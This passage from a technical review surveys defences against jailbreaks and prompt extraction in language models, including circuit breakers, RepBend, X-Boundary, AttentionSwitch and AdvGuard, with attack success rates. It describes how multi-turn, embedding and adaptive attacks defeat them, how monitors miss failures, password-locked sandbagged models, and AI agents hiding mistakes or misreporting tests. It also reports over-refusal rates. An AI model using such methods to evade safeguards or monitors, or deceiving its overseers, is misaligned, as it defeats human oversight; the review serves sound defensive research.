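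The researchers did test harmful actions by AI agents, using 100 requests to misuse tools, for example by sending a fraudulent email. Llama complied with 58% of the requests before the training and 8% afterwards. When the researchers forced the model to begin its response with a tool call, compliance fell from 82% to 14%. Llama's score for ordinary tool use rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0. The researchers had added harmful tool calls to the circuit breaker set, so they again knew what the harmful outcome looked like.

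### The original results

The table gives attack success rates from 2024, before and after circuit-breaker training. The averages cover ten tests, including some not shown in the table.

| Test | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 8.3% | 0.0% | 77.4% | 6.8% |
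| Request rewritten by another AI (PAIR) | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Translated request | 19.3% | 3.5% | 34.1% | 7.3% |
| Answer with a supplied opening | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Optimised input embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Average of ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |

Llama's average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8 to 68.3, and Mistral's stayed at 65.4. R2D2, a version of Mistral trained against GCG suffixes, resisted those suffixes better than the circuit-breaker version did, and they succeeded 7.8% of the time. But the average attack success rate against R2D2 across the ten tests was 31.7%, and it lost more of its ability to follow instructions. Training on harmful outputs thus carried over to other attacks much better than training against one attack family.

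Changing the activations may not be necessary. Zou and colleagues also trained probes on the same two datasets and stopped the original model whenever a probe flagged a token of its answer. They set the thresholds so that each probe would cause about as many refusals of ordinary prompts as the circuit breakers did. Across five of the tests, a small neural-network probe lowered average attack success on Llama from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. On Mistral, attack success averaged 14.3% with the probe and 11.2% with circuit breakers, though the probe did better on two of the five tests. However, the attackers did not know about the probe and did not try to evade it.

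### What re-evaluation found

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, contradicted the result for input embeddings by raising the attack success rate from 9.6% to 100% on Llama and from 15.7% to 100% on Mistral. They also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so the weakness isn't specific to this defence. These attacks need access to the model's weights because they alter the embeddings instead of the text. Schwinn and Geisler treat them mainly as a sanity check, since a company that keeps its weights private doesn't face them.

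The measured success rate of these attacks depends on the judge. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, ran embedding attacks on the same circuit-breaker Llama with 41 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded on 90% of the requests according to the HarmBench judge, but on only 29% according to the StrongREJECT judge. Simko and colleagues explain that the HarmBench judge often relies on the first few words and may label an answer harmful even if the rest is gibberish. This matters especially for circuit breakers, which are supposed to produce gibberish. Schwinn and Geisler also used the HarmBench judge, but they read 20 of the answers themselves and found only one that had been wrongly counted as a success.

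Text attacks can also defeat circuit breakers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that an adaptive attack succeeded against them on 100% of HarmBench requests.

The method increased refusals of harmless requests more than the first tests suggested. Zou and colleagues had measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, where the rate rose only from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama. On OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts are meant to sound harmful, it rose from 4% to 38.5%.

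*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast between two other collections of harmless prompts. With circuit breakers, the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that Llama answered fell from 92% to 52.4%, while the share for XSTest stayed at about 85%. The retain set included XSTest, so the training seems to have preserved answers to the kind of sensitive-sounding prompt it had examples of much better than answers to other kinds.

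Yousefpour and colleagues trained their own circuit-breaker Llama on different data, and it answered 89.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts while resisting attacks almost as well as the original version. Their training data included harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. The over-refusal therefore doesn't seem inherent in the method, but to avoid it, the builder has to anticipate which harmless requests will look suspicious.

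### Harmful replies that the model represents as benign

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to conversations with a single request. A multi-turn attack spreads the request over several messages, each of which may look harmless by itself. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested one such attack, Crescendo, on Llama-3-8B with and without circuit breakers, making 20 automated attempts at each of ten harmful goals. The attack succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% with circuit breakers. That is a reduction of about 16%, compared with an average of 90% for single requests.

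The average hides large differences between goals. When the goal was instructions for making an incendiary weapon, the success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1%, but it barely changed for most other goals.

To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues examined five conversations in which they had manually jailbroken the circuit-breaker model. They trained a classifier on activations from single-request examples, labeling answers from the circuit breaker set as harmful and answers from the retain set as benign. It correctly classified 99.9% of tokens in unseen examples. They then gave the model the final harmful reply from each conversation and varied how many of the preceding turns they included.

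The reply's activations changed with the conversation before it, even though its words stayed the same. As the researchers included more of the conversation, the classifier generally labelled fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful, and with the full conversation the reply's activations were closer to those of the benign examples. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the classifier labelled many more of the tokens as harmful. So the model represents its own harmful reply as benign if the conversation leads up to it gradually, and the circuit breaker isn't triggered because it responds to the activations it learned from single requests.

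In the two-dimensional example, training moves the activations behind harmful answers away from (3, 4). If a long conversation makes the model write the same harmful answer from activations of (4, −3), the rerouting loss does not change them because they are already perpendicular to (3, 4).

The finding contradicts the premise that many inputs lead to harm through a few internal states. It also contradicts Zou and colleagues' stronger claim that these states don't depend on the attack, since the states changed with the conversation even though the output was identical word for word.

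The content of the conversation seems to matter more than its division into turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues got nearly the same results when they pasted the whole conversation into a single user message. Hiding the model's earlier replies from it made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations and made little difference in others.

This evidence comes from five conversations, one type of attack and two versions of one model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also caution that their classifier may have learned to detect some difference between single requests and long conversations other than harmfulness.

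Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, report results that complicate the explanation. They tested three models against three kinds of multi-turn attack, looking for a direction that separates harmful conversations from benign ones in the activations at the end of the user's latest message. The separation became clearer as the conversations went on, so the activations do contain information about the harm. However, the directions differed between kinds of attack and were only weakly related to whether the attack succeeded.

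The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier on single requests and applied it to the model's reply. Husieva and Alvarez got their clearest results from directions fitted to multi-turn conversations and applied to the user's message. A direction learned from one kind of input can miss harm in another, as happened with probes for lies. But Husieva and Alvarez compared attack conversations with ordinary ones, so their directions may partly reflect the style of an attack. They did not test whether changing the activations along these directions changes the model's behaviour.

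Circuit breakers partly protect against multi-turn attacks. *D-Judge* (2026) tested five such attacks on Llama-3-8B and found that circuit breakers lowered the average success rate from 45.6% to 17.0%. The smallest drop was from 23.9% to 14.9%, and the largest was from 50.6% to 12.9%. The 17.0% isn't directly comparable with the 54.2%, because the tests used different attacks, different harmful requests and probably different standards for success. Both rates are far above the 3.8% average for single requests.

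### Adding conversations to the training data

An obvious response is to train the circuit breaker on examples from conversations. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *X-Boundary* by expanding the circuit breaker set with harmful answers to multi-turn attacks. The table shows the results on Llama-3-8B, with attack success rates in the first three columns and refusals of harmless prompts in the last two.

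| Version | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | OR-Bench refusals | PHTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% | 25.0% | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.7% |
| Circuit breakers with multi-turn data | 16.5% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 52.0% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 28.7% |

The added data reduced the success of all three attacks. The multi-turn examples came from the paper that introduced ActorAttack, so the results on RedQueen and Crescendo are better evidence that the protection extends to unfamiliar attacks. The model also refused about half of the harmless prompts in PHTest, so attack success may have fallen partly because the model now tends to refuse anything sensitive.

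Lu and colleagues attribute the refusals to the original losses, which do not explicitly separate harmful activations from those of harmless questions on the same subjects, such as a question about the health effects of an illegal drug. In the two-dimensional example, training could move the harmful answer's activations to (4, −3) even if a harmless question already had the same activations.

X-Boundary adds a loss to keep the model from refusing harmless requests. Training turns most harmful activations into ones that resemble a refusal, so the new loss makes the activations for refusals of harmful requests perpendicular to those for borderline but harmless requests. This kept most of the protection and caused far fewer refusals of harmless requests, but the builder also has to collect borderline harmless questions with good answers, in addition to the harmful answers and ordinary text.

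*MultiBreak* (2026), an independent benchmark, tested X-Boundary on a new collection of multi-turn attacks and found a similar effect. X-Boundary lowered the attacks' success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 62.1% to 18.1%, with the largest reductions for cyber intrusion, fraud and weapons.

### Changing where the activations go

Other successors redirect the activations to a different target. RepBend (Yousefpour and colleagues) uses ordinary distance instead of cosine similarity. It pushes the activations for harmful text as far as possible from their old values and pulls them towards one another. Pulling them together is meant to make the model refuse consistently instead of producing random nonsense.

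Across eight tests, RepBend lowered the average attack success rate on Llama to 3.1%, compared with 8.0% for the circuit-breaker model that Zou and colleagues released and 34.0% for the original model. On Mistral, the figures were 3.2%, 11.7% and 60.6%. The Llama model trained with RepBend also answered 89.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. But RepBend's training data included jailbreak prompts, so the method is not fully attack-agnostic. For this reason, Yousefpour and colleagues count one of the eight tests as familiar.

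RepBend's loss uses distance, and activations can always move further away, so the loss can fall without limit unless the builder stops training at the right time. The rerouting loss of Zou and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses the cosine and stops at zero. Simko and colleagues found damage in the released RepBend model, which scored 49% on grade-school maths problems, down from 75% for the original Llama.

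Their own method uses a triplet loss, which compares two distances instead of maximising one. For harmful text it is

max(0, *d*(*h*′, *p*) − *d*(*h*′, *h*) + *m*)

where *p* is the average of the new harmful activations, *d* is a distance and *m* is a margin. The loss reaches zero when *h*′ is closer to that average than to its old value *h* by at least *m*. Suppose *h* is (3, 4), *h*′ is (4, −3), *p* is (5, 0) and *m* is 5. With ordinary distance, the loss is about 3.2 − 7.1 + 5 = 1.1, so training continues, although the original rerouting loss would already be zero. A matching loss for harmless text keeps its activations near their old values and away from *p*.

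Simko and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3-8B. The adversarial version in the last row also disturbs the activations during training to produce harder examples, as LAT does.

| Version | GCG suffix | Stronger suffix attack | Embeddings, HarmBench judge | Embeddings, StrongREJECT judge | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.3% | 52.5% | 100% | 90.2% | 75.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 2.9% | 13.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% | 75.4 |
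| RepBend | 2.9% | 11.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% | 49.1 |
| Triplet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.9% | 12.2% | 74.3 |
| Triplet, adversarial | 0.0% | 3.8% | 75.6% | 4.9% | 74.9 |

The first four columns give attack success rates, using the HarmBench judge for both suffix attacks. The triplet versions did best against every attack. The ranking of circuit breakers and RepBend against embedding attacks depends on which of the two judges is used, and so does the ranking of the triplet versions. The embedding tests used only 41 requests and the others at most 80, so small differences mean little. None of these attacks was designed specifically against the triplet loss.

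Simko and colleagues also measured how well each defence generalises to harmful text in an unfamiliar form. They translated harmful requests and answers into five languages or capitalised letters at random, then compared how far the defence moved the activations for the altered and unaltered versions. A ratio of 1 means it moved both equally far. Using cosine distance and the worst alteration for each request, the average ratio was 0.49 for circuit breakers, 0.66 for the triplet method and 0.70 for its adversarial version. A smaller movement can still be enough, since only 3.5% of translated requests had succeeded against the original circuit-breaker Llama.

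### Blocked abilities and combined defences

Rerouting can block an ability without removing it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studies models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Its method for restoring the ability without the password recovered 99% of the lost performance in an ordinary locked model. When the researchers had also rerouted the activations that occur without the password, the same method recovered −11%, so performance got slightly worse. Other methods, including fine-tuning, recovered at most 19%. The paper describes the ability as gated rather than destroyed, and does not rule out that stronger methods tailored to each input would restore it.

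This is evidence that circuit breakers can be hard to undo with simple changes to a model, which is useful to defenders. It should also concern auditors, because someone could use the same training to hide a dangerous ability from an evaluation.

Researchers have also combined circuit breakers with other defences. The method in *D-Judge* rewrites a model's answers, without changing their meaning, to mislead the automatic judge that an attacker uses to refine an attack. This method alone lowered the average success rate of the five multi-turn attacks to 10.7%, and adding circuit breakers lowered it to 3.0%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) combines circuit breakers and LAT with filtering of the pretraining data, and reports that this combination gave the best resistance so far to tampering with a model whose weights are public. The filtering, like the circuit breaker set, requires the builder to decide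 in advance which knowledge is dangerous.

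## Testing a defence on attacks withheld from its design

A withheld-family test measures how well a defence works against attack families that its developers did not use to design, train or tune it. Researchers use these tests to support the claim that a method is threat-agnostic. The result is weak evidence for this claim if the developers had information about the withheld families, or if those families closely resemble the ones they used.

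The idea became established in image classification. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) objected that researchers mostly tested defences against small changes to pixels, although real attackers change their methods over time and have no reason to keep to one. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, tests image classifiers on attacks absent from training, including four they invented for it. Existing defences, including some built to resist changes to pixels, gave little protection against these attacks.

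*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) gives a formal definition. A threat model assigns to each input *x* a set *N*(*x*) of versions that the attacker may use. The risk of a model *f* is its average loss when the attacker picks the worst version of every input:

*L*_N(*f*) = E[max over *x*′ in *N*(*x*) of ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *y*)]

The developer trains against a source threat model *S*, and the attacker uses a target threat model *T*. The attacker is unforeseen if *T* contains everything in *S* and more. For example, *S* might allow small changes to pixels, while *T* also allows rotating the image. The risk under *T* cannot be lower than under *S*, because the attacker chooses from a larger set.

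A withheld-family test usually measures the withheld attacks on their own. Suppose a classifier fails on 10% of images after small pixel changes and on a different 10% after rotation. Results listed by family would show a 10% failure rate for each, but an attacker who can use either method succeeds on 20% of the images.

### How to run the test

A strict version has five steps:

1. Sort the attacks into families by how they work, before running any experiments.
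2. Choose the build families, which the developers may study, and withhold the others.
3. Build the defence using only the build families and harmless examples. This includes choosing its settings and its alarm threshold.
4. Freeze the defence.
5. Run the withheld families and report every result, together with the results on harmless examples that the developers also withheld.

If there are only a few families, researchers often withhold each one in turn and retrain the defence every time.

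In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) followed these steps closely. They attacked Laya, an open model that reads a text and chooses among listed options, for example to label a customer's message as positive, neutral or negative. They wrote 18 attacks in four build families and 49 in nine withheld families. Before running any withheld attack, they recorded a hash of one defence's source code. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the code, so readers can check that the defence stayed the same.

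The harmless examples in step 5 matter because a defence that refuses everything would stop every withheld attack. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that standard fine-tuning on 30 examples made five language models reject 96.1% of attacks on average. But the fine-tuned models gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of ordinary harmless requests.

The test should also include unfamiliar kinds of harmless input. Khan and P tried several checks for suspicious answers and set each check's threshold to flag 5% of familiar harmless inputs. The checks flagged 8% to 18% of harmless inputs that were in other languages or used a new set of options.

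### How information leaks into the design

Khan and P measured one kind of leak by writing two filters that clean a text before it reaches Laya. They based the frozen filter only on the build families. They wrote the "informed" filter before seeing any results, but with the list of withheld families in mind. The table shows attack success rates for a version of Laya that they fine-tuned.

| Attacks | No filter | Frozen filter | Informed filter |
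|---|---|---|---|
| Build families, added sentences | 22.9% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Withheld families, added sentences | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Withheld family, Unicode tricks | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |

The informed filter did worse on the build families and much better on the withheld ones, although it was built without any test results. Its rules are also broader, so knowing the list doesn't explain the whole gap. The frozen filter has some leakage too, since the same people wrote all the attacks and knew that the withheld families existed.

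Tuning can also leak information about withheld attacks, though less visibly. In one version of AttentionSwitch, a defence against jailbreaks, the harmful training examples are all plain requests rather than jailbreaks. But Obidov and colleagues chose the settings using ten examples each of plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes, then tested the defence on human-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes as unseen families. Choosing a few settings with thirty examples probably conveys little about these attacks, but they weren't entirely withheld from the design.

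Attack families with different names can also work the same way. The main version of AttentionSwitch trains on all three of those families and leaves six others for testing. Five of the six use the model's gradients to search for text that overcomes a refusal, as GCG does, and one of these five is a variant of GCG. Only PAIR, in which another AI rewrites the request, works in a clearly different way. The test therefore covers fewer than six new methods.

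All of these attacks were public before Obidov and colleagues designed their defence, so they knew what it would have to withstand. The developers of the underlying models may also have known about some of the attacks and trained the models to refuse them. Without any added defence, the five models already rejected an average of 71.2% of the attacks, with a range of 43% to 87%. Results on withheld attack families therefore need to be compared with the undefended model's results, or the defence will get credit for the effects of any earlier safety training.

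### Sentences carried over and characters did not

Khan and P also fine-tuned Laya on examples that contained added attacks from the build families. They trained a control model on the same number of extra examples without the attacks. The control matters because fine-tuning without the added attacks had already cut the success rate of the withheld sentences from about 61% to 33%.

| Attacks | Control | Trained on all four build families |
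|---|---|---|
| Build: commands and named answers | 20.0% | 0.4% |
| Withheld: new sentences | 33.4% | 3.4% |
| Withheld: edited descriptions and decoy options | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Withheld: disguised commands and repeated mentions of an option | 15.1% | 6.6% |
| Withheld: Unicode tricks and irrelevant filler | 25.4% | 20.2% |

The large drop for new sentences may not show strong generalisation, because a model trained on only one build family, commands to choose a given option, reduced the success of the withheld sentences by the same 30 points. Khan and P conclude that the defence carries over to attacks that share a form, a sentence in the text that names an option. If that description is right, the withheld sentences were hardly a separate family.

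Khan and P predicted in writing beforehand that training on one family of attacks would help with that family and little else, but this prediction failed. Of their 16 predictions, six failed and five held only in part. People who write attacks may be poor judges of how different their attack families are to the model.

The defence failed on Unicode tricks for a different reason, which is that it learned little resistance to the similar attacks it trained on. One of the build families also alters characters, but training on that family alone lowered the success rate of its own attacks by only 5.8 points, and that of the withheld Unicode tricks by 3.7 points. Similarity between families helps only if the defence has learned to resist the family it trained on. The average in the table's last row combines two different outcomes. Training on all four build families cut the success rate of Unicode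 tricks by 3.0 points from about 35%, and that of irrelevant filler by 7.4 points from about 17%.

The experiments cover one type of model and artificial texts, and most attack families contain five or fewer attacks, so the figures could differ for attack families that other researchers withhold.

### Training on plain harmful requests

AttentionSwitch leaves a language model's weights unchanged and adjusts a fifth of its attention heads. While the model reads the prompt, the defence multiplies the output of each chosen head by

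*α* = exp(*λ* tanh(*q* · *w* / √*d* + *b*))

where *q* is a list of *d* numbers that the head computes to decide which earlier tokens to use. The defence learns *w* and *b* for each head, and also learns which heads to adjust. With *λ* = log 5, the factor *α* stays between 1/5 and 5, so the defence can weaken or strengthen a head but cannot change the direction of its output.

The smallest version uses 15 harmful requests with refusals and 15 harmless requests with ordinary answers for training. Obidov and colleagues varied the type of harmful request and tested each version on nine families of attack, including plain harmful requests. The table shows averages over five models.

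| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Harmless but sensitive-sounding requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (undefended model) | 71.2% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| GCG suffixes only | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 10.1% |

Plain requests worked about as well as a mixture that included jailbreaks. The builder therefore needs examples of the harmful outcome that the model should refuse, but almost no information about attacks, so the method is threat-agnostic in the weaker sense.

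A likely reason is that the jailbreaks in the test all disguise the same general kind of harmful request. The undefended models refused 90% of undisguised requests of this kind, and the refusals in the training data were modelled on theirs. AttentionSwitch may therefore mainly strengthen the models' existing tendency to refuse. This explanation gives no reason to expect protection against a harm that the model has never learned to refuse.

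The average also includes weaker results. With plain requests only, DeepSeek-7B rejected 84.7% of the requests rewritten by another AI, and OpenChat-3.5 rejected 85.1% of the human-written jailbreaks.

### Four families with a common pattern

Near-perfect results on withheld attack families may mean that the families are too similar. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions through repeated questions. AdvGuard doesn't use the chatbot's internals, but its evaluation raises this problem, which applies equally to methods that do.

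AdvGuard first checks each query by itself. It then links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough, which builds a graph of related queries. If a group of linked queries has an unusually large total similarity, a small neural network decides whether it is an attack. The network receives the strength of each link and the way the links connect, but not the text of the queries.

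Nayan and colleagues withheld each of four attack families in turn. The detector caught between 99.90% and 100% of the attacks in each withheld family, for an average of 99.98%, and raised no false alarms on about 1,000 harmless graphs.

The four families generate queries by paraphrasing, by numerical optimisation, with a trained AI agent and by random mutation. Each can produce a long series of related queries, which is the pattern AdvGuard is designed to detect. The families may therefore be almost indistinguishable to a network whose input excludes the words of the queries. Training a second network to identify each family from its graphs would test this. If that network did no better than chance, withholding one family would have been a weak test of AdvGuard against unfamiliar attacks.

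Other results suggest that this test was easier than normal use. With attacks mixed into ordinary traffic, AdvGuard caught between 91.1% and 100% of attack queries and flagged up to 3.4% of harmless ones. Nayan and colleagues chose the similarity threshold partly by comparing how well different values detected attacks. They acknowledge that attackers could evade the detector with very short sessions or highly varied wording, and exclude attackers who cooperate across several accounts. A withheld attack family using one of these tactics would be a more demanding test.

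The small number of families also limits the conclusion, however many queries each contains. Even if the four were a random sample of all possible families, a detector that works on only 47% of families would pass all four tests about 5% of the time, since 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05. To rule out a detector that fails on one family in 20 with the same confidence, researchers would need to test 59 families and see it succeed on all of them. In practice, the families aren't a random sample, because researchers use attacks that somebody has already invented and published.

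### When the withheld family really is different

Results are less favourable in network intrusion detection, where detectors decide whether each flow, a numerical summary of a connection between computers, is an attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained four kinds of detector, withholding one attack family at a time. Each detector's threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless flows. The table gives the share of each withheld family that the detectors caught, averaged over five runs. The last column shows results for an isolation forest, a one-class detector that learns only from harmless flows.

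| Withheld family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding a server (DoS) | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Flooding from many machines (DDoS) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Botnets | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% | 1.7% |
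| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| Average | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% | 10.5% |

The four trained detectors caught at least 99.9% of attacks from families they had trained on. They also caught every DDoS flow when DDoS was withheld, probably because the training data still included DoS, which produces similar traffic. Excluding DDoS lowers the transformer's average detection rate on withheld families from 22.8% to 7.4%. When DoS was withheld and DDoS was in the training data, the two tree-based detectors, random forest and XGBoost, caught nearly all DoS flows, but the transformer caught only 3.8%.

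The isolation forest had an AUROC of 0.88 but caught only 10.5% of attacks. Another one-class detector, an autoencoder, had an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 4.6%. At a false positive rate of 1%, an attack has to look stranger than 99% of harmless traffic, which includes many odd cases. These detectors used the least advance information about attacks and did worst on average, though they did better than most of the others on port scans. Both are simple detectors that use traffic statistics, so the result doesn't directly predict how one-class monitors would do on a language model's activations.

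Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, and added withheld families only to check that the substitute was valid. The substitute failed this check, because the detectors caught far more of the altered attacks than of the withheld families. Even under the strongest realistic alteration, they caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of flows, depending on the detector. On a second dataset, the random forest caught 83.3% of withheld families on average and the convolutional network 28.5%, again well below their results on altered attacks.

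Single runs were also unreliable. The transformer caught 88.2% of botnet flows in one run and none in the other four, although the runs differed only in the random choices made in sampling and training. Zaro recommends reporting withheld families separately from altered attacks and publishing the result of every run at a fixed, realistic false positive rate, which requires a few more training runs.

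### An attacker who can choose

The attacks in a withheld-family test don't depend on the defence, but a real attacker can try several, see which one works and improve it. The average success rate of fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well the best attack they could find would work.

If each of *N* attacks works on a given input with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is

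1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Khan and P's 34 withheld attacks succeeded 5.3% of the time on average against the version of Laya trained on all four build families. But at least one of the attacks worked on 57.9% of inputs, which is about eleven times the average rate. If the attacks had been independent, that figure would have been about 84%. It was lower because the attacks tended to succeed on the same inputs.

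The frozen filter helped little when the attacker could choose among the 34 withheld attacks. A single withheld attack succeeded 18.1% of the time with the filter and 23.2% without it. When the attacker could use the best of the 34, the rates were 84.2% and 87.0%. Khan and P point out that this attacker only selects from a fixed list, and that one who optimised text against the model could succeed more often.

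Obidov and colleagues ran two of their attack methods directly against the defended models. The table shows average success rates over five models, with AttentionSwitch trained only on plain requests.

| Attack | No defence | Defence, fixed attacks | Defence, attacks aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 30.5% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| Requests rewritten by another AI (PAIR) | 51.1% | 6.2% | 18.5% |

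This version had not trained on either attack family, but both success rates more than doubled once the attacks could respond to the defended model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate for PAIR rose from 1.7% to 21.7%. The defence still helped, and on average did better than the two other internal defences tested in the same way. However, these were standard attack programs that nobody had redesigned to exploit how AttentionSwitch works.

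The same limit applies to AdvGuard. When Nayan and colleagues placed it between two attack programs and the chatbots they targeted, the programs recovered the exact hidden instructions at most 1% of the time, compared with 73% to 95% without a defence. The programs adjust to the chatbots' replies, including refusals, but they don't try to avoid sending a series of similar queries.

Studies of adaptive attacks have reached much the same conclusion for almost a decade. According to Khan and P's review, researchers bypassed ten detectors of altered images in 2017 and six of nine defences in 2018. In 2020 they defeated thirteen defences whose developers had already tested them against adaptive attacks. The review also cites three 2026 studies reporting that defences against prompt injection fail once the attacker adapts, even when almost no attack on a fixed benchmark succeeds. In 2025, an adaptive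 attack by Nasr and colleagues also defeated circuit breakers.

The 2020 result suggests that people other than a defence's designers should also attack it. The designers may lack the time or incentive to break it, and they are likely to miss the same weaknesses they missed when designing it. Even when an adaptive attack fails, the defence may still have a weakness that the attacker did not find. Withheld-family tests remain useful because they take little effort to run and can reveal large gaps early. If a defence fails against fixed attacks that were not designed to target it, researchers do not need an adaptive attack to show that it is weak.

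### Failures that have no attacker

Many failures that concern safety researchers don't involve an attacker. A coding agent may learn in training to hide its mistakes, or a group of agents may start to cooperate in ways their developers didn't expect. Training and the circumstances of use determine how often such failures occur and what they look like.

Neither withheld attack families nor adaptive attacks are a sample of the failures nobody specified in advance. People invented the withheld attacks to overcome a refusal or change an answer, so a high detection rate on them doesn't establish whether the defence would catch an agent that misreports its test results. Adaptive attackers search for the worst case, which may be too pessimistic if nobody is searching for the defence's weak points in practice. They may also miss the failure entirely, since an attacker who wants instructions for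 a weapon has no reason to look for the conditions under which an agent starts to cheat.

ARC's essay on mechanistic anomaly detection describes a more unusual case, in which a model predicts the world honestly but reasons that it might be in a simulation. Whoever runs the simulation may, by the model's reasoning, introduce errors at important moments, so its predictions change at exactly those moments. Nobody attacked the model or planted a trigger, and its predictions would be reasonable in ordinary conditions. A model that deliberately deceives its operators is closer to an adaptive attacker, because it could use information about the monitor to decide how to act.

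Researchers could test a defence against failures that involve no attacker by withholding a mechanism instead of an attack family. One of ARC's proposed experiments uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Small patterns called gliders travel diagonally across it. A model predicts the readings of two sensors, and in every trusted example where the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has passed both. In the withheld cases, two unrelated gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart. The detector has to detect this different cause even though the readings are identical.

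Another proposal uses a detector of squares in generated images. The detector normally responds because the image contains a square, but in a noisy image four separate lines may form one by accident. ARC expects a classifier trained on labelled examples to solve such problems fairly easily, and considers them nontrivial only for a method that sees no examples of the second mechanism. The tests have no attacker, but someone still has to think of both mechanisms in advance, so these tests too cover only failures that people can imagine.

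### Making the defender commit first

Christiano's proposal that the defender commit first, from the same essay, would be a stricter test. It concerns backdoors and has three steps:

1. The defender commits to a detection algorithm, including the rule for setting its threshold.
2. The attacker then trains a model that performs a normal task on clean data but produces an unusually large output when a trigger is present. The backdoor must have minimal effect on clean data.
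3. The algorithm receives the model, the clean data and new inputs with large outputs. It has to decide which of these outputs come from the backdoor.

The attacker creates the attack after the defender has designed the algorithm, so the attack can't influence the design. An attacker who can read the algorithm can also adapt the attack to it. Scoring is easy because the attacker knows which inputs contain the trigger. Researchers can run the whole exercise on very small models.

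Khan and P's procedure only partly makes the defender commit first. They froze their filter before running the withheld attacks, but they had already written those attacks themselves. To meet the condition fully, they would have had to publish the filter and then ask other people to write new attacks.

If the cryptographic assumptions behind Christiano and colleagues' result on logic circuits hold, no efficient algorithm can beat every possible attacker, so a defender who has committed to an algorithm can only hope to beat attackers with realistic methods and resources. How much a win proves would then depend on how many people tried to defeat the algorithm and on their skill, time and computing power.

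No one can produce a natural failure on demand, but a developer could still test a monitor on natural failures that played no part in its design. The developer would freeze the monitor, its threshold and its trusted set, then test it only on incidents discovered later. For example, a monitor frozen in April 2026 could have been run on the records of the OpenAI agents that later set up their own message board. The developer would need to keep the activations, or keep the model and transcripts to recompute them. Testing would also be slow, because each serious incident adds only one new kind of failure, and it would take dozens of successes to give much evidence that the monitor would catch the next one.
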